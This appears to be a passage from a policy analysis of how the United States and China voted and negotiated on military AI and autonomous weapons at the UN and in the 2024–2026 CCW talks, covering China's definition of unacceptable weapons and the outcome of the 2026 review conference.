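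The United States also changed its votes on subjects other than AI. In 2024, the First Committee approved without a vote its texts on environmental norms in disarmament agreements and on preventing an arms race in outer space, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). A year later the United States voted against both. It was also the only state to oppose a paragraph in the resolution on the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Because the United States cast so many new votes against texts, its new vote against the military AI text can be explained without reference to that text's wording.

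However, the administration doesn't refuse every UN process on new technology. At the same meeting on 6 November, the United States joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for cybersecurity, with reservations about cost and about references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. The mechanism will meet every year and cost far more than three days of talks in Geneva. But it works by consensus, which gives Washington a veto, and its members had negotiated it over several years. AI may also matter more to the administration, which regards American leadership in it as a national asset.

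Policy therefore seems to explain most of the reversal, with the Geneva exchanges serving as a convenient objection. This administration seems very unlikely to vote for the 2024 text as it stood.

The delegate added that the United States would welcome engagement with other countries on military AI outside the UN. Three months later, in A Coruña, the United States declined to endorse a text that other countries had written outside the UN. The two positions are compatible if Washington meant only engagement among allies or on terms it had set.

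Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against 80/58 in the full Assembly. Russia's delegate said the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, exaggerated the risks of military AI and gave weight to non-inclusive formats such as REAIM. He thought states could discuss the subject in the existing UN Disarmament Commission at no additional cost. Russia feared Western control while the United States feared UN control, so we can infer little from their shared vote about what rules either would accept.

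### China's votes in New York and its refusal in Seoul

China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in September 2024. About eight weeks later, it voted in the First Committee for the first resolution on military AI. South Korea and the Netherlands, which sponsored the resolution, had also co-hosted the summit, so China can't have declined to endorse the Blueprint because of who the hosts were.

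The vocabulary can't have been decisive either. Like the summit documents, the resolution refers to "responsible" AI in the military domain, a phrase that several governments disliked. Iran called the notion of responsible application ambiguous and saw a "selective and restrictive tendency" in it. Mexico objected that the sponsors had decided in advance what "responsible" meant, and pointed to the gap between countries that already use military AI and those that don't. Jin Liang of *Beijing Daily* later made similar complaints about REAIM. Yet China did not join Iran in abstaining on either resolution.

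On its face, this supports the view that Beijing cares most about the forum. Reaching Critical Will lists China among the states that explained their votes on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025 and on nuclear command in 2025, but not among those that explained their votes on military AI. That silence also fits the view, since delegations mostly explain their votes to record reservations, and China may have had few.

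But the two documents also differ in content. The Blueprint has clauses on human control in nuclear decisions and on keeping military AI from irresponsible actors, while the resolution mainly requests a report and offers voluntary help to poorer countries. China had its own reasons to like that offer. At the meeting where the committee approved the resolution, China's delegate complained that export controls were widening the technology gap between North and South. Voting for the resolution had almost no downside for China and required nothing new of its armed forces.

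On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on resolutions 80/57 and 80/58 at the same meeting. China supported the one about exchanging views and abstained on the one that pointed towards negotiations on a particular class of weapon. Both votes took place in the UN, so a preference for that forum can't explain the difference, and something in the content must have mattered. China may have opposed a treaty, or it may have disliked how the text described the weapons or the talks in Geneva.

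The content of the texts explains China's other choices at least as well as the forum does. Outside the UN, China endorsed the vague Call to Action but declined the three more detailed texts. If it had decided by forum alone, it should have refused the Call to Action and supported resolution 80/57. Its actual choices are all consistent with accepting general texts and avoiding specific ones.

The cases are still few, and knowing that China declined a text can make it easier to label that text "specific". The forum may also affect how China expresses its doubts. At a summit it can only endorse a text or not, but in the General Assembly it can also abstain, which signals reservations without opposing the majority. China's vote for the Dutch and South Korean text shows that it will support their work at the UN when the content is mild, but not that it would have accepted the Blueprint's wording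 there.

### The vote on nuclear command

Of the three series of resolutions, only the nuclear one explicitly requires human control, and it has by far the least support. The Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution, 80/23, with 118 votes in favor. On the same day, the autonomous weapons resolution received 164 and the military AI resolution 167. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against 80/23.

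The United States, Britain, France and China had all accepted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in some form, so these votes should not be read as a rejection of it. Like the Blueprint's nuclear clause, Resolution 80/23 goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers the whole system of command, control and communications. It also ties its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a link that nuclear-armed states tend to resist.

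Some governments without nuclear weapons also had doubts, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted for the draft but said the draft did not address what is special about ensuring human control in the nuclear field. It also said one paragraph confused general digital risks with risks specific to AI, and the text could have said more about how AI might help prevent nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt, by contrast, said the sponsors had given up too much to win support.

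The United States did not discuss AI in nuclear command in its own remarks that day. It referred the committee to a joint explanation that France had delivered for the three Western nuclear powers, and blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on arms control. It singled out China's nuclear build-up, which it called the largest since the Cold War. With relations this strained, neither country had much reason to let a resolution written by Mexico extend what their leaders had agreed in Lima.

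### The Geneva exchanges and China's four principles

The exchanges that the Assembly ordered in resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva in June 2026. They were open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. Russia had predicted that they would turn out like the 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where, in its view, a limited number of states had restated well-known positions.

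The United States did not attend, in keeping with its vote. Its absence is stronger evidence of its position than the vote, because attending would have committed it to nothing and would have let it argue against the "global governance regime" it feared. China sent its disarmament ambassador. By then the two governments had moved far apart in practice on who should write the rules. China was using the UN process to promote its own ideas, while the United States was trying to deny that process any authority.

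In October 2026 China set out its position under four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Its representative had stated the first in A Coruña eight months earlier. "Inclusive consultation" fits China's long-standing preference for the UN over smaller groups.

"Responsible use" is more surprising, because Jin had dismissed the phrase as vague in February and Russia had called it Western. China's adoption of it suggests that the dispute over REAIM was never mainly about the wording, or that Beijing now prefers to supply its own definition. "Differentiated regulation" probably means different rules for different kinds of system, in line with China's distinction in Geneva between unacceptable autonomous weapons and the rest. The effect of the first principle depends on this third one, because Beijing can call for human control everywhere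 and still leave most of its own programmes alone if it reserves strict rules for a narrow class of weapons.

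## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

China developed its distinction between kinds of autonomous weapons in Geneva, where governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols, each on a type of weapon. The usual precedent for a protocol on autonomous weapons is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had used it. The laser protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, and the convention had 128, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

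The parties adopt protocols by consensus, so a government can block one it never meant to join. It might do so because a treaty can discredit a weapon even among states that haven't joined it. India urged the other parties in September 2026 to avoid "stigmatization" of emerging technologies. Allies that had joined a protocol might also hesitate to fight alongside a country using weapons that the protocol banned.

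Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has done the detailed work, also by consensus. The parties renewed its mandate in November 2023 and asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in CCW 2025). The "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced that draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on, so delegates called it the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still opened with a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, much of it on single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, as Bruun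 and colleagues record. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and that the word could leave a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China gave the expert group five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon in a 2018 position paper. In a 2022 working paper, it assigned those characteristics to a class of "unacceptable" weapons and described a second, "acceptable" class. The table applies the five characteristics to a loitering drone. The drone circles over an area and picks its own target, but an operator can recall it.

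| Characteristic | Meaning in China's papers | The recallable drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes, if armed |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Probably not, since an operator can step in |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it looks for a defined type of target |
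| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software is fixed |

The papers do not specify whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, but China almost certainly means that it must. If one were enough, lethality alone would make every armed system unacceptable. The drone therefore falls well outside the ban. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if an enemy jammed the radio link and the operator could no longer recall the drone. "Impossible to terminate" seems to describe a weapon's design, in which case jamming would not bring the drone under the ban.

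Critics object that a ban this narrow would cover few real weapons, or none. A commander would have little use for a machine that nobody can stop, that attacks indiscriminately and that changes its behaviour unpredictably. The law of war also already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would mostly repeat an existing rule. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces, called Beijing's position "strategic ambiguity" in a 2018 article for Lawfare.

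China does not seem to have answered the criticism directly, but its description of acceptable weapons partly addresses it. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must respect the law of war. If "at any time" is meant literally, the drone with the jammed link would fail that condition even though the ban does not cover it, and so would many weapons that cannot be called back after launch. It is unclear whether China wants these conditions in a treaty or only as principles that each state applies for itself.

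In 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that it was not proposing to ban their development. China can therefore support a binding ban while its armed forces continue to adopt AI. Such a ban would restrict China little, because it would cover only a narrow class of weapons and allow research even on those. China could also point to American opposition to any treaty. Its support may still be sincere, since governments often propose bans on weapons they don't want, but we can learn little from it about which useful weapons China would give up.

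Recent Chinese statements give less detail. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that "relevant weapon systems" should remain under human control, that the CCW was the most appropriate forum and that negotiation was necessary. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, called for "substantive progress as soon as possible" but did not mention a ban or the two classes. It also called for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs", a phrase that could justify almost any position on a particular weapon.

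### The American case against a treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. If they cannot use a weapon within those rules, they may not use it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March 2026 that Washington and Moscow both consider existing law sufficient.

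Governments disagree about what existing law requires. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue that it already implicitly requires human control and judgment, according to Bruun and colleagues. The United States regards control and judgment as useful ways to comply, but not as legal requirements. Two armies could therefore accept the same law and field very different weapons. Austria warned in September 2026 of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty could settle these disagreements, though only for its members, and a detailed non-binding text could narrow them.

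The Biden administration objected to a treaty partly because of timing. In March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument, because states still had basic disagreements. According to the outlet, Washington feared that a treaty would hobble legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that complied, while ignoring the dangers of algorithms outside weapons. In 2024 the United States told the UN that autonomous weapons should be defined by what they do, which is select and engage targets, because a definition based on technical sophistication or "levels" of autonomy could soon be obsolete.

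According to 日本時事新聞, the Trump administration argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that a non-binding text would be best because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The administration added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions.

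Both administrations opposed treaty negotiations, but for different reasons. Saying it was "not the right time" left open the possibility of negotiating later, whereas the advantages claimed for a non-binding text in 2026 would apply in any year. The argument that a non-binding text would be faster is reasonable, since ratifying a treaty can take years. But the same paper proposed finishing a first version only by the end of 2029, so Washington was not pressing for a quick result.

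The larger change under Trump was in New York, where the United States began voting against the resolutions on autonomous weapons. In Geneva its tone was surprisingly warm. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegate called the experts' work "a collective success", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate proposed subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law. Three months earlier, the United States had skipped the UN's exchanges on military AI, also in Geneva. The American veto in the CCW probably explains much of the difference. The CCW talks also cover only the law of war, and the administration had objected to applying human rights law to military AI.

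### The text agreed in September 2026

By the last session, from 31 August to 4 September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors government positions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition still made it uncertain whether delegates would adopt anything.

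The group reached consensus that day. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreed elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. They exclude attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses both the specific target and the timing.

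The loitering drone is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon under the agreed text but falls outside China's unacceptable class. China could accept both definitions without contradiction, because the September description covers weapons that states should handle carefully as well as weapons they should ban. Under the text, armed forces should operate the drone within a responsible human chain of command and limit its types of target, its time in the air and the area it searches. They should also be able to deactivate it where feasible, which is a weaker condition than China's requirement that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

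The elements also call for measures against biased data and automation bias, and repeat that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Much of this resembles the American declaration of 2023. The agreed passages on the human role use both "control" and "human judgment". The American delegate specifically praised these passages, even though the Pentagon's directive uses the term "judgment". The United States had accepted the word "control" but not a separate legal duty of control.

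Russia accepted it too. Its delegate said that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide on the "specific forms and methods". Panama complained that the text no longer included guidance on applying judgment and control in practice. All 128 parties could therefore agree on human control while each state largely decided for itself what that control required.

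Opinions differed on how much the group had achieved. France's delegate said the report contained "clear prohibitions". According to 日本時事新聞's summary of an ICRC paper, the ICRC thought the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had broad support but was not in the final text. Austria said a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC's assessment seems fairer, because a ban on using weapons unlawfully adds little to the law unless states also agree on which weapons or uses it covers.

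### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide what came next. Campaigners counted about 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). On the opening day, Reuters expected the United States and Russia to oppose binding negotiations (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

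Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. They wanted delegates to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text, with a report to the next review conference in 2031. A third proposal, in a conference paper, would have allowed two years to draft a protocol.

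| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Text of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In September the American delegate called for "more annual sessions", but the American proposal in November kept the group's existing ten days of meetings a year. The plan would have given the group about as much meeting time over three years as the old mandate had, to produce a non-binding text.

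Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

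The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) dated the outcome to Saturday, so the talks probably ran past midnight. The parties endorsed the September elements and gave the group two more years to "elaborate" a text. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group must also consider whether humanitarian law needs further development and recommend a legal form for the text, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

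This is a modest advance on the previous mandate, because the group must now write the text instead of a list of elements. Supporters of a treaty kept a binding protocol as an option and got a report much earlier than the United States had proposed. The United States and Russia avoided a commitment to negotiate and kept their veto, since the group must also agree on its 2028 recommendation by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. States that want to go faster could move the talks to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Neither route would bind a great power that stayed out.

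### China's part in the outcome

China is largely missing from accounts of the November conference. It was not among the seven states, and the final document does not identify which governments objected to what. At the previous review conference, in 2021, China's ambassador Li Song presented a position paper and called for international rules on military AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

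China's clearest public statement on the new mandate, made at the September preparatory meeting, was only a few sentences long. Its delegate welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention", and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. The delegate did not mention a ban, a deadline or the legal form of the eventual text. China was also fairly quiet in the expert group. Automated Decision Research counts 26 governments that spoke at least five times in March 2026, and China is not among the 25 it names.

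In October, three weeks before the conference, China abstained when the First Committee urged CCW parties to move to negotiations. The abstention is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for a treaty, because the resolution favored the forum that China prefers. China may want to negotiate only about the narrow class of weapons it defines as unacceptable, and may have expected talks based on the September elements to go further. It may also have been content to let Washington and Moscow take the blame for a delay that suited it. There is too little on the public record to say how much each motive mattered.

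The adopted mandate matches what China asked for in September, but it makes the question of legal form harder to avoid. When the group writes its recommendation in 2028, China will have to accept or block any proposal for a binding protocol, and say whether its support for a ban extends beyond weapons with the five characteristics.
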